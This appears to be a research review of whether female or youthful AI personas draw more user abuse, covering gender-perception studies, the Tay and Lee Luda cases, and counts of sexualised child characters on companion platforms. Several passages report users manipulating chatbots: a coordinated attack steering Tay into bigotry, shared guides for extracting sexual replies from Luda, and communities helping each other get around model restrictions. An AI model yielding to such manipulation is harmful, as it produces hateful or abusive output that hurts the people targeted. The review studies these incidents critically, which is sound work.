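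The results for chat-room names fit this explanation. Salon's *Do you hide your gender online?* (2006) recalls that in the mid-1990s reporters asked whether women should choose gender-neutral addresses or handles to avoid harassment. By Salon's account, ambiguous names in Meyer and Cukier's study drew about 25 malicious messages a day, compared with 100 for female names and 4 for male ones.

A simple model reproduces that middle position. Suppose a sender treats an ambiguous name exactly like a female name if it seems female, and exactly like a male name otherwise. If p is the share of the time it seems female, then

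100p + 4(1 − p) = 25

which gives p ≈ 0.22. Senders would need to read ambiguous names as female only about a fifth of the time to produce the observed number. The real process was surely messier, but the calculation shows that ambiguity needn't have any effect of its own. An average of two reactions is enough.

Users also guess the gender of products with no obvious gender cue. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (2023) found that people tended to see ChatGPT as male, both after watching it provide information or summarise text and without any demonstration. The result held across several rating scales and when the researchers asked people to give ChatGPT a name. This perception could reverse when the researchers highlighted ChatGPT's ability to offer emotional support.

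Users may infer a gender from an assistant's task, which complicates any study with an "ungendered" control. If the assistant summarises documents, many users may assume the control is male, and the study will then compare a female persona with a mostly male one. If it offers comfort, users may see the control as female, which could hide a real effect of gender. Researchers can address this by asking users what gender they perceived. None of the figures for CarbonBot, for example, show whether its users saw it as ungendered.

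*A Cracked Mirror* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had five text conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose how the model should perform gender on a seven-point scale, and participants then rated their chat partner's gender on the same scale. The researchers also randomized the topics, so subject matter shouldn't correlate with gender. The experiment studied perception, not abuse, but a study of abuse could use its method to separate the gender a designer intended from the gender users perceived.

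### Experiments with language-model assistants

The obvious next step would be to randomly assign users a female, male or ungendered version of one language model and count the abuse, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison between 2024 and 2026. Zeng and colleagues note that the studies of gendered abuse predate language-model assistants and say that they used small laboratory corpora. The second description does not fit ConvAbuse or the Alexa Prize count, since both came from live systems.

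*Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations* (2024) proposes to pair users with female, male or neutral agents and examine the language they use, but it has no results. A further experiment would vary the agent's role as well as its gender, for instance by making a female agent either a personal assistant or an expert in technology. That would help to separate reactions to women from reactions to servants, which comparisons of commercial assistants can't do.

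The closest completed experiment is *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), which gave AI and human partners gender labels and measured how participants treated them. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female more than they exploited humans with the same label, and they distrusted AI partners labelled male more than they distrusted men. A bare label therefore affected behaviour even when people knew their partner was a machine, which counts somewhat against the idea that ELIZA's name was too weak a cue to matter. But the experiment did not measure what participants said to their partners, and someone could easily exploit a partner without wanting to insult or proposition them.

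Fast Company Middle East reports that research by Borau found "female" chatbots far more likely than "male" ones to receive sexual harassment and threats. The article gives no figures and doesn't identify the bots or users studied, so it doesn't show how large the difference was or whether it holds for language models.

The gap may exist partly because the experiment would have to be large. If 1% of conversations with the male version are abusive and the female version raises the rate to 2%, a researcher needs about 2,300 conversations per persona, each with a different user, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the researcher needs about 7,700 per persona.

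Measuring the share of abuse that is sexual is just as demanding, because only abusive conversations count. Distinguishing a share of 40% from one of 20% takes about 80 abusive conversations per persona. If 1% of conversations are abusive, that means collecting about 8,000 conversations per persona.

Volunteers in a laboratory are also likely to behave better than ordinary users. Cercas Curry and colleagues warn that people may be less abusive when they know a conversation isn't private, and volunteers usually learn this when they give informed consent. If the rate of abuse in the laboratory fell to 0.1%, detecting a doubling would take more than 20,000 participants per persona. A study with a few hundred volunteers would probably find no difference even if one existed.

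## Why a gender cue might change how people behave

There are four main explanations for why users might abuse a female assistant more than a male one, or abuse it differently. People may apply their stereotypes of women and men to machines. A human-like character of any gender may loosen users' restraint. The assistant's role as a servant may matter more than its gender. Users may abuse assistants for making mistakes, and gender may affect only the words they choose. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they predict different results.

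| Explanation | Female and male assistants compared | What else should affect the amount of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | The female one gets more sexual abuse, and perhaps more abuse in total | What the user believes about women |
| Human-likeness | Little difference, but both get more than a robot | How human the character seems |
| Servant role | No difference if both do the same job | Whether the character takes orders |
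| Frustration | The same total, in different words | How often the assistant fails |

### Stereotypes applied to machines

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others ran experiments under the slogan "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises the results. People were polite to polite computers, had gendered expectations of computers with gender cues, and favoured computers on their own team. They did so even though they denied that computers deserved social treatment, which suggests the reaction was automatic.

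These findings explain how a voice alone could bring a stereotype to mind, but not why users become abusive. Stereotypes of women include warmth and helpfulness, and expecting those traits in an assistant doesn't give users a reason to insult it. De Angeli and Brahnam suspected that this line of research too often left out users' unpleasant responses. They concluded from their Jabberwacky logs that people treat a talking computer less as a person than as something between an object and a human. If so, users might apply a stereotype of women to an assistant without being as polite to it as they would be to a woman.

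The original experiments also mostly involved single sessions with simple computers that remembered nothing. It is unclear how well the results apply to an assistant that someone has used every day for a year.

### A cooperation game with labelled partners

The preprint *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) describes an experiment by Bazazi and colleagues that tested whether gender stereotypes carry over to AI. The study appeared in the journal iScience in December 2025. In July 2023, 402 people in the United Kingdom played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma online, with a different partner each round. Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they score 70 points each, and if both defect, they score 30 each. Someone who defects against a cooperating partner scores 100. Points were worth money, so players earned more by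 defecting against a cooperative partner than by cooperating.

In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants read that the bots had picked their own gender after training. The partners did not exist, and software chose their moves at random.

Participants also predicted each partner's move, so the researchers could distinguish players who defected to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate from those who defected out of distrust, expecting their partner to defect too.

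Participants cooperated with humans 52% of the time and with AI 49% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But exploitation was the motive for 40.6% of defections against AI and 29.5% of defections against humans, or about 21% and 14% of all rounds.

The gender figures need the same conversion. Exploitation accounted for 48.6% of defections against partners labelled female and only 18.4% of those against partners labelled male. But participants defected less often against female partners, so these percentages exaggerate the difference. Multiplying each by the defection rate gives exploitation as a share of all rounds:

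female: 41.4% × 48.6% ≈ 20%

male: 60.3% × 18.4% ≈ 11%

The same calculation for every label, with human and AI partners combined, gives the following results.

| Partner's label | Cooperated | Exploited the partner | Distrusted the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 20.1% | 21.3% |
| Male | 39.7% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 18.9% | 32.5% |

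Participants exploited female partners almost twice as often as male ones, but they exploited non-binary and genderless partners about as often as female ones, so male partners were the exception. Participants expected male partners to defect, and people can't exploit a partner they expect to defect. The result could therefore come from a low opinion of men's cooperativeness rather than contempt for women.

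The stereotypes carried over to machines, though in a weaker form. Participants cooperated with women 23 percentage points more often than with men (62.2% against 39.1%). The gap between female and male AI partners was 15 points (55.0% against 40.3%).

Two claims in the published summary are less well supported. The first is that participants exploited female AI more than female humans. Exploitation was most common against female AI in the preprint, but the simulations behind this result tested whether players' choices were related to their predictions and didn't directly compare female AI with women. The second is that participants distrusted male AI more than men, but according to the preprint's results section, defection through distrust was most frequent against human men.

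Exploitation in this game is different from abuse. It requires no hostile words, depends on expecting the partner to cooperate, and earns the player money, whereas insulting an assistant earns the user nothing. People also cooperated most with partners labeled female, so if the game measured hostility, the result would mean that people were nicest to female partners.

The size of the effect may also depend on the country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people's readiness to exploit AI partners is not universal, and all of Bazazi and colleagues' participants lived in the United Kingdom.

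### Human-likeness and perceived minds

Chatbot logs give some support to the idea that any human-like form makes users less restrained. In the 18/10/2 figures, even the male body drew much more sexual talk than the robot. In 283 conversations with Cleverbot, a web chatbot, users were more aggressive and made more sexual comments when it behaved more like a human. But nobody had varied Cleverbot's behaviour experimentally, and users' aggression could have made it seem more human if starting a quarrel got livelier replies.

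*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) measured verbal abuse of virtual robots and found that the less of a mind participants thought a robot had, the more aggressively they responded to it. A robot's human-likeness did not predict aggression by itself.

Keijsers, Kazmi and Eyssel found that participants who saw more mind in a robot were generally less aggressive towards it, but more aggressive if the researchers had first made them think about threat. Participants also punished a virtual robot more harshly than a physical one, except when the researchers had primed them with both power and threat. People may therefore treat an on-screen assistant more harshly than a physical robot.

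Gender affects how human a machine seems. *The most human bot* (Borau, Otterbring and colleagues, 2021) reports five online studies in which more than 3,000 participants saw female bots as more human than male ones. Some measures asked about humanness openly. Subtler ones asked which emotions people attributed to each bot, and implicit ones tested how readily people associated female bots with "human" rather than "machine". In an article for The Conversation, the researchers reported the same pattern on all of the open and implicit measures and most of the subtler ones. IAST's *Female robots are seen as being the most human. Why?* attributes the pattern to the belief that women are warmer and feel more emotion, rather than to beliefs about competence. In a health setting, people expected a female bot to treat them more as individuals, which made them more favourable to using AI.

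Human-likeness is hard to separate from gender, because replacing a male persona with a female one probably also makes the character seem warmer and more human. The female persona should then get more abuse if human-likeness makes people less restrained, but less if people are kinder to a machine that seems to have a mind.

Loosened restraint explains the logs better, because female bots drew more sexual talk and more swearing. But warmth might both encourage sexual advances and discourage insults, and a total that combined the two would hide this. At the least, the findings on warmth count against the simple claim that a female persona attracts hostility, since people seem to like female bots, though some of those people also harass them.

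### The role of servant

*Verbal abuse in human-chatterbot conversations*, based on an ethnographic study, proposed that abuse reflects an imbalance of power in which the user is the master and the chatbot the slave. On this account, users are rude partly to distinguish themselves from the machine. People who abuse machines don't necessarily approve of it, though. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 video clips of violence and abuse, and their moral judgements did not differ significantly between robot and human victims.

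Subordination could explain why people abuse assistants of any gender. It produces a gender gap only if female personas are more likely to be in serving roles, which is often the case. Grassini et al. (2026) note that people associate feminine robots with healthcare and housework and masculine ones with security, and that they rate robots more highly when gender and job match. Companies that follow these preferences will therefore tend to give their helpers female voices.

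There is little direct evidence for the servant explanation. *Mindless Robots get Bullied* primed some participants to feel powerful, on the hypothesis that they would then see less mind in the robot. The priming didn't have that effect, and the less human-like robot received significantly less abuse in the power condition. This counts against the idea that power leads to abuse, although feeling powerful in a laboratory differs from giving orders to an assistant every day.

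Users also abuse characters that are not servants. People were abusive to Jabberwacky, which existed to chat. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) cites a study in which nearly 40% of students were abusive to a virtual agent used in education, even under supervision.

A better test would vary both role and gender. A male assistant should get more abuse than a female technical expert if role matters more, and less if stereotypes of women matter more.

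### Mistakes and frustration

Frustration with an assistant can take a gendered form. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a female-sounding voice that answered visitors' questions in a cathedral. Its designers had programmed it to end the conversation when people repeatedly strayed from the subject. When it did this to one group, a visitor called it "a whore". Being cut off evidently provoked the insult, and the voice probably influenced the choice of word. But there was no male-voiced robot for comparison, so it is impossible to know whether that visitor would have insulted one.

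The Chatbot Arena data also suggest that unsatisfying replies provoke hostility. Zeng and colleagues examined about 721,000 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. Their word list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others. With controls for factors such as the reply's length and place in the conversation, the odds of a flagged message were 1.56 times as high after an apology and 1.97 times as high after a refusal. When they also controlled for whether the user's previous message was flagged, the figure for apologies fell to 1.25, so much of the association comes from users who were already hostile.

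The apologies themselves may not cause the hostility. Assistants tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, and over half of the apologies Zeng and colleagues checked did nothing to fix the problem. Models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, probably because they were better models with calmer users.

Insults and threats also became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the word list flagged 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages as hostile. Many of these flags were false alarms, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

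Frustration with a reply can't explain abuse in the first message, because the assistant hasn't replied yet. Zeng and colleagues found that jailbreaks and other forms of pressure were most common in first messages, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in second messages. A persona could influence people who arrive with a prepared jailbreak only through what they know or see before they start typing.

Frustration alone is also a poor explanation for what users say. About half of the abuse that Cercas Curry and colleagues recorded was sexual or sexist, yet someone annoyed by a wrong answer could call the assistant stupid. Frustration might still lead users to insult the assistant, while its gender might affect which insults they choose. But this explanation is less convincing because "bitch" was also common in the abuse of the ungendered CarbonBot.

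### The same mistake in three voices

Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, tested how people react when assistants with different voices make the same kind of mistake. They analysed data from 40 people, 21 women and 19 men, who each completed six simulated shopping tasks with a smart speaker that an experimenter secretly controlled. The voice was feminine, masculine or ambiguous, and the six assistants had neutral names such as Cloud and Galaxy.

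In each task the assistant misunderstood one item, for example by confusing "flour" with "flower". It got the item right on the second attempt, then either apologised or offered a $10 credit. Mahmood and Huang recorded whether people interrupted it during the mistake, how they reacted, and how satisfied they were with the way it handled the problem.

Men interrupted in 19.8% of tasks and women in 9.6%. The odds were 2.32 times as high for men, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 4.89, so the true difference could be very small or very large. The assistant's voice had no significant effect on interruptions, but the percentages imply only about 33 interruptions, or roughly 11 per voice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Interrupting is also much milder than abuse, and someone who hears the wrong item may interrupt just to save time.

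People did respond differently to the voices in other ways, rating the feminine voice as the most human-like of the three and as more competent than the masculine one. They also rated it as warmer than the ambiguous voice, but not significantly warmer than the masculine one. The ambiguous voice leaned masculine, with an average rating of 3.93 on a scale from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine), so the experiment provides little evidence about voices whose gender people can't place.

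Mahmood and Huang also report that men showed more non-verbal reactions to an apologetic assistant with a feminine voice (1.47 on average) than to one with a masculine voice (0.61). They interpret this as a preference for the feminine assistant, but the count included frowns and shaken heads as well as smiles, laughs and nods, so it measures how much men reacted and not necessarily how much they liked the assistant.

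The assistant's voice made no significant difference to satisfaction ratings, which are the nearest thing to a test of whether people forgive a warmer assistant more readily. Offering $10 instead of an apology raised the average rating from 4.22 to 4.47. With only 40 people, a small effect of voice is still possible, but for now the idea that users forgive female assistants more is a plausible guess.

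### Which users are abusive

In Mahmood and Huang's experiment, men interrupted the assistant about twice as often as women did. The gap was smaller in Bazazi and colleagues' game, where men exploited AI partners in about 24% of rounds and women in about 18%. But both men and women cooperated more often with AI partners labelled female than with those labelled male. Women cooperated with 61% of the female partners and 44% of the male ones, and men with 48% and 36%.

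A user's general hostility may matter more than their gender. Strait and colleagues chose 20 Twitter users who had sent an abusive tweet to Bina48 or Sophia, two robots built to look like women, and 20 who had sent a harmless one. They then read the 50 tweets each user had posted closest to that time. In the first group, 15% of these tweets were abusive, compared with 3% in the second.

Strait and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have been in a bad mood rather than habitually unpleasant, because all the tweets came from around the same time. Both robots looked female, so the study can't show whether the same people would also have abused a male robot. It does suggest that much of the abuse comes from people who are also abusive elsewhere and may need little encouragement from a persona.

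If a small group is responsible for most of the abuse, a persona could raise the attempt rate either by making those people more abusive or by attracting more of them. Attracting more of them would be a selection effect, most obviously where users choose a character in order to mistreat it. A small laboratory study might miss both effects because it could include few or no abusers. If 2% of people abuse assistants, a random sample of 40 has about a 45% chance of including none of them.

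## Personas presented as young

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of assistants that differ only in apparent age. The experiments on gender were not designed to vary age, and the best-known scandals involve chatbots that were both young and feminine. The claim that youth invites mistreatment therefore depends on a few public cases and on counts of user-built characters.

The clearest statement of the claim came from one of those cases, in early 2021, when South Korean users were sexually harassing Lee Luda, a chatbot presented as a 20-year-old student. The entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong argued that a woman of that age is an easy target, according to the Korea Times article *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021).

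That argument combines age with gender, and it could be right even if youth did not affect abuse of male personas. Suppose an experiment found abuse in 10 of every 1,000 conversations with an older man, 10 with a young man, 15 with an older woman and 30 with a young woman. Youth would double abuse of the female persona but would not change abuse of the male one.

### Three kinds of youthful persona

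A young adult persona, such as Luda, is a character aged about 18 to 29. A teenage or child persona is a minor, judging by its stated age, school year or appearance. Some adult personas have a childlike voice or face.

A young persona's age matters because flirting with a 20-year-old character on a companion app may be ordinary use, while sexual role-play with a child character may be a crime. An adult persona that looks like a child is harder to classify, since users may respond to the picture and ignore the stated age. No study seems to have tested how they respond.

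Public accounts often blur the categories. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* calls Microsoft's chatbot Tay a "teen AI" in its headline, but Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes Tay as mimicking young adult women. Luda is also hard to classify. South Koreans at the time usually counted ages a year or two higher than the international count, so the makers may have had an 18- or 19-year-old in mind. Oh describes Luda's picture as showing a slender, youthful girl with big eyes. When the bot produced hate speech, the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, compared it to an "immature child". Kim meant that the software was inexperienced, but someone could easily mistake the remark for a description of the character.

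A clean test would change only the character's stated age, from 20 to 50, keep the name, gender, picture style and replies the same, and ask users how old they thought the character was. It would be unethical to run the same experiment with a child persona to see whether users engaged in sexual talk, so evidence about child personas will probably remain observational.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote like a young woman fluent in internet slang and adapted its replies to the messages it received. Within a day it was posting racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, according to IBTimes UK.

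Tay's attackers apparently wanted to make a Microsoft product publish bigotry, which is adversarial targeting rather than sexual harassment. Vijeyarasa's article for the University of Technology Sydney nevertheless cites Tay, along with Luda, to show how quickly the abuse of feminised AI escalates. The attackers could influence the bot's output and embarrass a famous company in public, and they would have had the same opportunity if Tay had sounded older.

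Tay's persona might still have contributed to the abuse. Nazi slogans are more incongruous coming from a cheerful young woman than from a program with no persona, and incongruous screenshots spread well. This is a guess, though, because Microsoft didn't release an older or male Tay on the same terms.

Oh doubts that Tay and Luda learned hate speech from users. Tay produced it within hours and Luda within days, which Oh considers too fast for learning and more consistent with biased training data. This argument is convincing for Luda, which did not learn from conversations after its release, but less so for Tay, because a crowd can send a Twitter account a great deal of text in a few hours and Microsoft itself described an exploit. Either explanation concerns how the companies built the bots and would apply to a persona of any age.

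### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, released Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. According to Oh, a post about sexualising the bot appeared a week later on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men. Users of such forums shared guides to getting sexual replies. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes Luda as "effectively hijacked by users". Scatter Lab defended the bot on 8 January and suspended it on 11 January.

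Unlike the attack on Tay, this was clearly sexual harassment of a young female persona. But the harassment alone didn't end the service. Luda had also made hateful remarks about lesbians and other groups, and Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages without proper consent. *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021) reports that the regulator later ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000. Oh notes that the company acted only after the privacy allegations, so the speed of the suspension is weak evidence of how much abuse Luda received.

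*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the best count of what users did. It draws on 639 screenshots of chats with Luda that users had posted to a fan board between 1 and 8 January 2021. Three researchers labelled each screenshot, first for the type of conversation and then for whether the user was testing the bot.

| What the screenshots contained | Number | Share |
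|---|---|---|
| Friendly or romantic conversation | 267 | 41.8% |
| Sexual perversion or harassment | 89 | 13.9% |
| Hate speech or controversial social issues | 61 | 9.5% |
| Introductions and simple games | 55 | 8.6% |
| Other | 167 | 26.1% |

Among the posted conversations, friendly and romantic chats outnumbered sexual harassment by three to one. People post the conversations they find funny, touching or shocking, so this ratio can't be generalized to all of Luda's users. The sample also ends just as trolls were arriving on the board, and later posts might have included more harassment.

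The labels for testing are more informative about users' motives. In 49% of the screenshots, Cho and colleagues saw no sign of a test. In another 18%, the user was checking the technology, for example by repeating a sentence or typing deliberate mistakes. In 23%, the user was testing Luda's reaction to hate speech or harassment, pressing it for opinions on social issues, or trying to get private information. In the remaining 10%, the user tried to use Luda for sexual satisfaction or to make it submissive. Much of this was curiosity about a new kind of software, and a chatbot of any apparent age might have aroused it.

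Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) published a second paper on the same screenshots, *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*. They judged that 16% of posters had been pleasant to Luda in the chat but mocked it in the title of their post. The researchers agreed less often on this label than on any other. Still, the finding suggests that some users were performing for the board's readers, and researchers who studied only the chat logs would count those users as friendly.

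Neither paper compares Luda with another persona, so neither shows whether a 40-year-old or male character would have drawn less abuse. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), Kim says that the company had expected harassment because of its experience with earlier services, and that neither the user's gender nor the AI's matters much. Scatter Lab was in a position to know, but it had a reason to deflect blame from the character it had designed, and Kim gave no figures and did not mention age.

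Luda's replies are another possible cause of the abuse. The training data came from an app that analysed couples' messages for signs of affection, and Oh reports that Scatter Lab removed material that did not fit a female student, such as talk of military service or professional work. The persona therefore shaped what the bot learned to say as well as how it looked. Cho and colleagues noticed that Luda often seemed to enjoy insulting or harassing remarks. A warm reply to harassment could encourage users to continue, whatever age they imagined Luda to be. To separate the effect of the replies from that of Luda's apparent age, Scatter Lab would have had to give the same model an older face and name.

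The filters were weak as well. Chae reports that Scatter Lab tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and banned offensive words that came up, but about 820,000 people then used it. If one user in 5,000 could find a way round the filter on their own, the pilot would have had only a 33% chance of including at least one such person, while the public service would have had about 164. Once one of them posted a guide, other users could follow it.

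Scatter Lab's intended audience was also quite different from the forum users. Oh reports that Choi Ye-ji, the product manager, said the company chose a female character partly because most of the development team were women and partly because the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. If so, the persona may have suited most of its users, while publicity brought in people who wanted to humiliate it.

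### Similar personas with different fates

Other chatbots with young, feminine personas ran with much less trouble. Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China two years before Tay, and replaced Tay with a similar bot called Zo. Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in 2022.

| Chatbot | Launched | Where people used it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice | 2014 | Chinese messaging services and other platforms | Millions of users and no attack like the one on Tay |
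| Tay | March 2016 | Public posts on Twitter | Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
| Zo | December 2016 | Kik, then other messaging services | Ran until 2019 despite some offensive replies |
| Luda | December 2020 | Facebook Messenger | Scatter Lab suspended it after 19 days |
| Luda 2.0 | October 2022 | Scatter Lab's own app | Continued alongside a male character |

All five characters in the table were young and feminine, so those features can't explain why some failed and others lasted. The features could still have raised the attempt rate for all five. Testing that would require an older or male character released in the same way, and the table has none.

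Microsoft itself compared Tay with Xiaoice, which it said some 40 million people used, as Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts. Motherboard reports that Xiaoice never experienced the kind of abuse that Tay did. IBTimes UK calls Xiaoice a "virtual girlfriend" for thousands of users, so it must have received plenty of romantic talk, and probably some harassment, but it was not the target of a campaign to make it say something disgraceful in public. *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites the journalist Peter Bright's suggestion that the bots' surroundings made the difference. Stricter moderation on Chinese platforms is an obvious possible explanation, but nobody has tested it.

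The damage from provoking a chatbot seems to depend partly on whether it replies in public. Tay replied publicly, so every successful provocation immediately had an audience. Zo mostly talked in private messages, where an offensive answer caused less damage. When Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent, for example, Microsoft kept it running. Luda's conversations were also private, but screenshots made them public.

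Novelty is a more plausible cause. Luda attracted over 350,000 users within days, many of whom had never seen a chatbot write so naturally, and the screenshots show their astonishment. Zo and the second Luda were less novel. Zo launched after people had already made a joke of Tay, and the second Luda launched 21 months after Scatter Lab suspended the first.

The two versions of Luda are the closest match because the persona stayed the same. Lee's report for the Asia Business Daily, *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*, lists a new model that generated its own sentences, a detector for abusive users and a system of penalties. Scatter Lab also moved the bot from Facebook Messenger to its own app. Because these changes came together, the calmer relaunch can't be credited to the filters alone, but it shows that a company can run this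 persona without another public collapse.

Scatter Lab said that 99.56% of the new Luda's replies in a random sample were safe. That figure measures the bot's output, not its users' behaviour, which could have been as bad as before. At that rate, someone who receives 300 replies would see 1.3 unsafe ones on average.

Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* describes Luda later running alongside Kang Da-on, a 25-year-old male art student. Rates of abuse for the two would allow a better comparison because they would come from the same firm at the same time, but Scatter Lab does not seem to have published any. Any difference between the rates could reflect the characters' genders, their small difference in age, or which users chose to talk to each one.

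### Characters presented as children

The evidence on child personas concerns a different population of users, those on platforms where people build and share characters. *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), written for the research company Graphika, covers five of these platforms. Its infographic gives a count of over 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors. CyberScoop adds that these bots were openly advertised as such, so the count leaves out any that were not.

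Most of Graphika's total may come from a single platform. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the figures and attributes 7,140 sexualised female minors to one site, along with about 4,000 characters labelled as underage. Together these exceed 11,000, so either the two counts overlap or the site accounts for nearly all of the total. The site also includes underage categories in its standard options for new characters, so the product itself is part of the explanation.

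Graphika counted characters, not users or conversations. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Character.AI, one of the five platforms, favoured characters who were young adult men. Its dataset contains 5.76 million characters from about 338,000 creators, an average of 17 each. If the makers of the sexualised child characters were equally productive, fewer than 600 people could have made 10,000 of them. The number of people who talk to those characters could be far larger.

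The figure for confirmed illegal material is much smaller than Graphika's because it counts reports of images, whereas Graphika counted characters by their labels. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that gets child abuse images removed from the internet, acted on 17 reports of AI-generated material from one chatbot site, according to IWF's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*.

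An older operation shows that a child persona can attract many offenders when they think the child is real. In 2013 the Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, created Sweetie, a computer-generated girl who appeared to be a ten-year-old from the Philippines. Staff used the character in chat rooms for about ten weeks. About 20,000 people approached it, and the charity gave police information on about 1,000 adults in 71 countries who had offered money for sexual acts.

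The adults who talked to Sweetie believed she was a child, so their behaviour is evidence about crimes against children and doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that childlike bots draw abuse. If they had known the character was software, some might have lost interest, and others might have felt freer because no child was involved. The charity also had no adult character for comparison, and it went to places where it expected to find offenders. Meyer and Cukier's chat-room study has the same problem of mistaken identity, though it did compare several names.

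### Rules for young users and rules for young characters

Most of the new chatbot laws protect children who use chatbots and do not directly regulate how old a character appears to adult users.

California's SB 243 (2025) requires operators to tell minors they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit output, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington, and reports that 2026 laws on minors include limits on sexual content and on chatbots that simulate romance with children.

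Some measures do address the persona. New York's S9051B restricts chatbots from posing as real or fictional people in ways that could mislead minors, according to Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots*. A bill before the US Senate Judiciary Committee defines an AI companion partly by whether it presents a persistent persona. In both, the persona matters because of its effect on a young user. A 40-year-old character that courts a 14-year-old would be a concern under such rules, while an adult's role-play with a child character falls mainly under other laws.

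McGlynn and colleagues, who cover the law in England and Wales up to 9 March 2026, conclude that the old offences of obscenity and misuse of a public communications network could apply to role-play that simulates child abuse. They think prosecutions are unlikely because awareness is low and the police have other priorities. They call for an urgent review of the criminal law and a new offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm.

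Platforms' rules have a similar gap. Character.AI's policies prohibit grooming, sexual harassment and child abuse material, but McGlynn and colleagues found no public document governing what the model may do in an abusive role-play. In October 2025 the company announced that it would ban users under 18. The ban protects children from the characters but leaves open which characters adults may create.

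### Demand as a selection effect

People who build or search for a sexualised child character usually wanted one beforehand. López G. and colleagues describe communities on Reddit, 4chan and Discord whose members help each other make characters and get around models' restrictions. The 10,000 characters are therefore evidence of a selection effect, and don't show that a young persona would change how an ordinary user behaves.

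Suppose 50 of a platform's 10,000 users want abusive role-play with a child character. If the platform has child characters, those 50 will seek them out, and almost every conversation with those characters will be abusive, but the share of users who want this is still 0.5%. If the operator removes the characters, that share will fall only because some of the 50 leave. Others will stay and try to turn an adult character into a child.

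McGlynn and colleagues make the stronger argument that such role-play can desensitise users and serve as a rehearsal for abuse. If they are right, the characters change users as well as attracting them. Testing this would require following users over time, and there is little research so far. Their review of more than 2,300 studies found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls.

For a designer, a selection effect can be as serious a problem as a causal one. If a character brings in 200 more users who try to obtain illegal or abusive material, the operator has to deal with them and faces the same legal risk from the model's output, whether the character changed what they wanted or only attracted them to the platform.

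The company that trained the model may have had no control over the persona. CyberScoop reports that some of the bots Graphika found ran on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so a model's safeguards have to work whatever age a user gives a character. Evaluators' safety scores for child characters measure how well the model's safeguards work, but they don't measure what draws people to these characters.

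Young adult personas raise a related problem because they attract young users. Scatter Lab wanted teenage girls to talk to Luda, and Motherboard describes Tay as an attempt to reach teenagers. A character designed to feel like a friend of the same age may therefore bring children into a product where some adults are looking for someone young.

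## Companion characters that users choose or build

Smart speakers mostly come with a persona their maker chose, but people who use companion bots often pick the persona or write it themselves. *Ideal technologies, ideal women* (Depounti, Saukko and Natale, 2022) describes how users of Replika, a companion app, choose their bot's name, gender, skin colour and avatar. For $69.99 a year they can also set a relationship status, and most subscribers choose a romantic one, according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*. On Character.AI, a creator can add several thousand words of instructions on how the character should behave.

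Gender and apparent age are therefore part of what these users want. New York Magazine reports that some Replika users, mostly men, have several AI women, while others, mostly women, have an AI husband and children. If the AI women received more sexual talk than the AI husbands, that could be because different people created them for different purposes.

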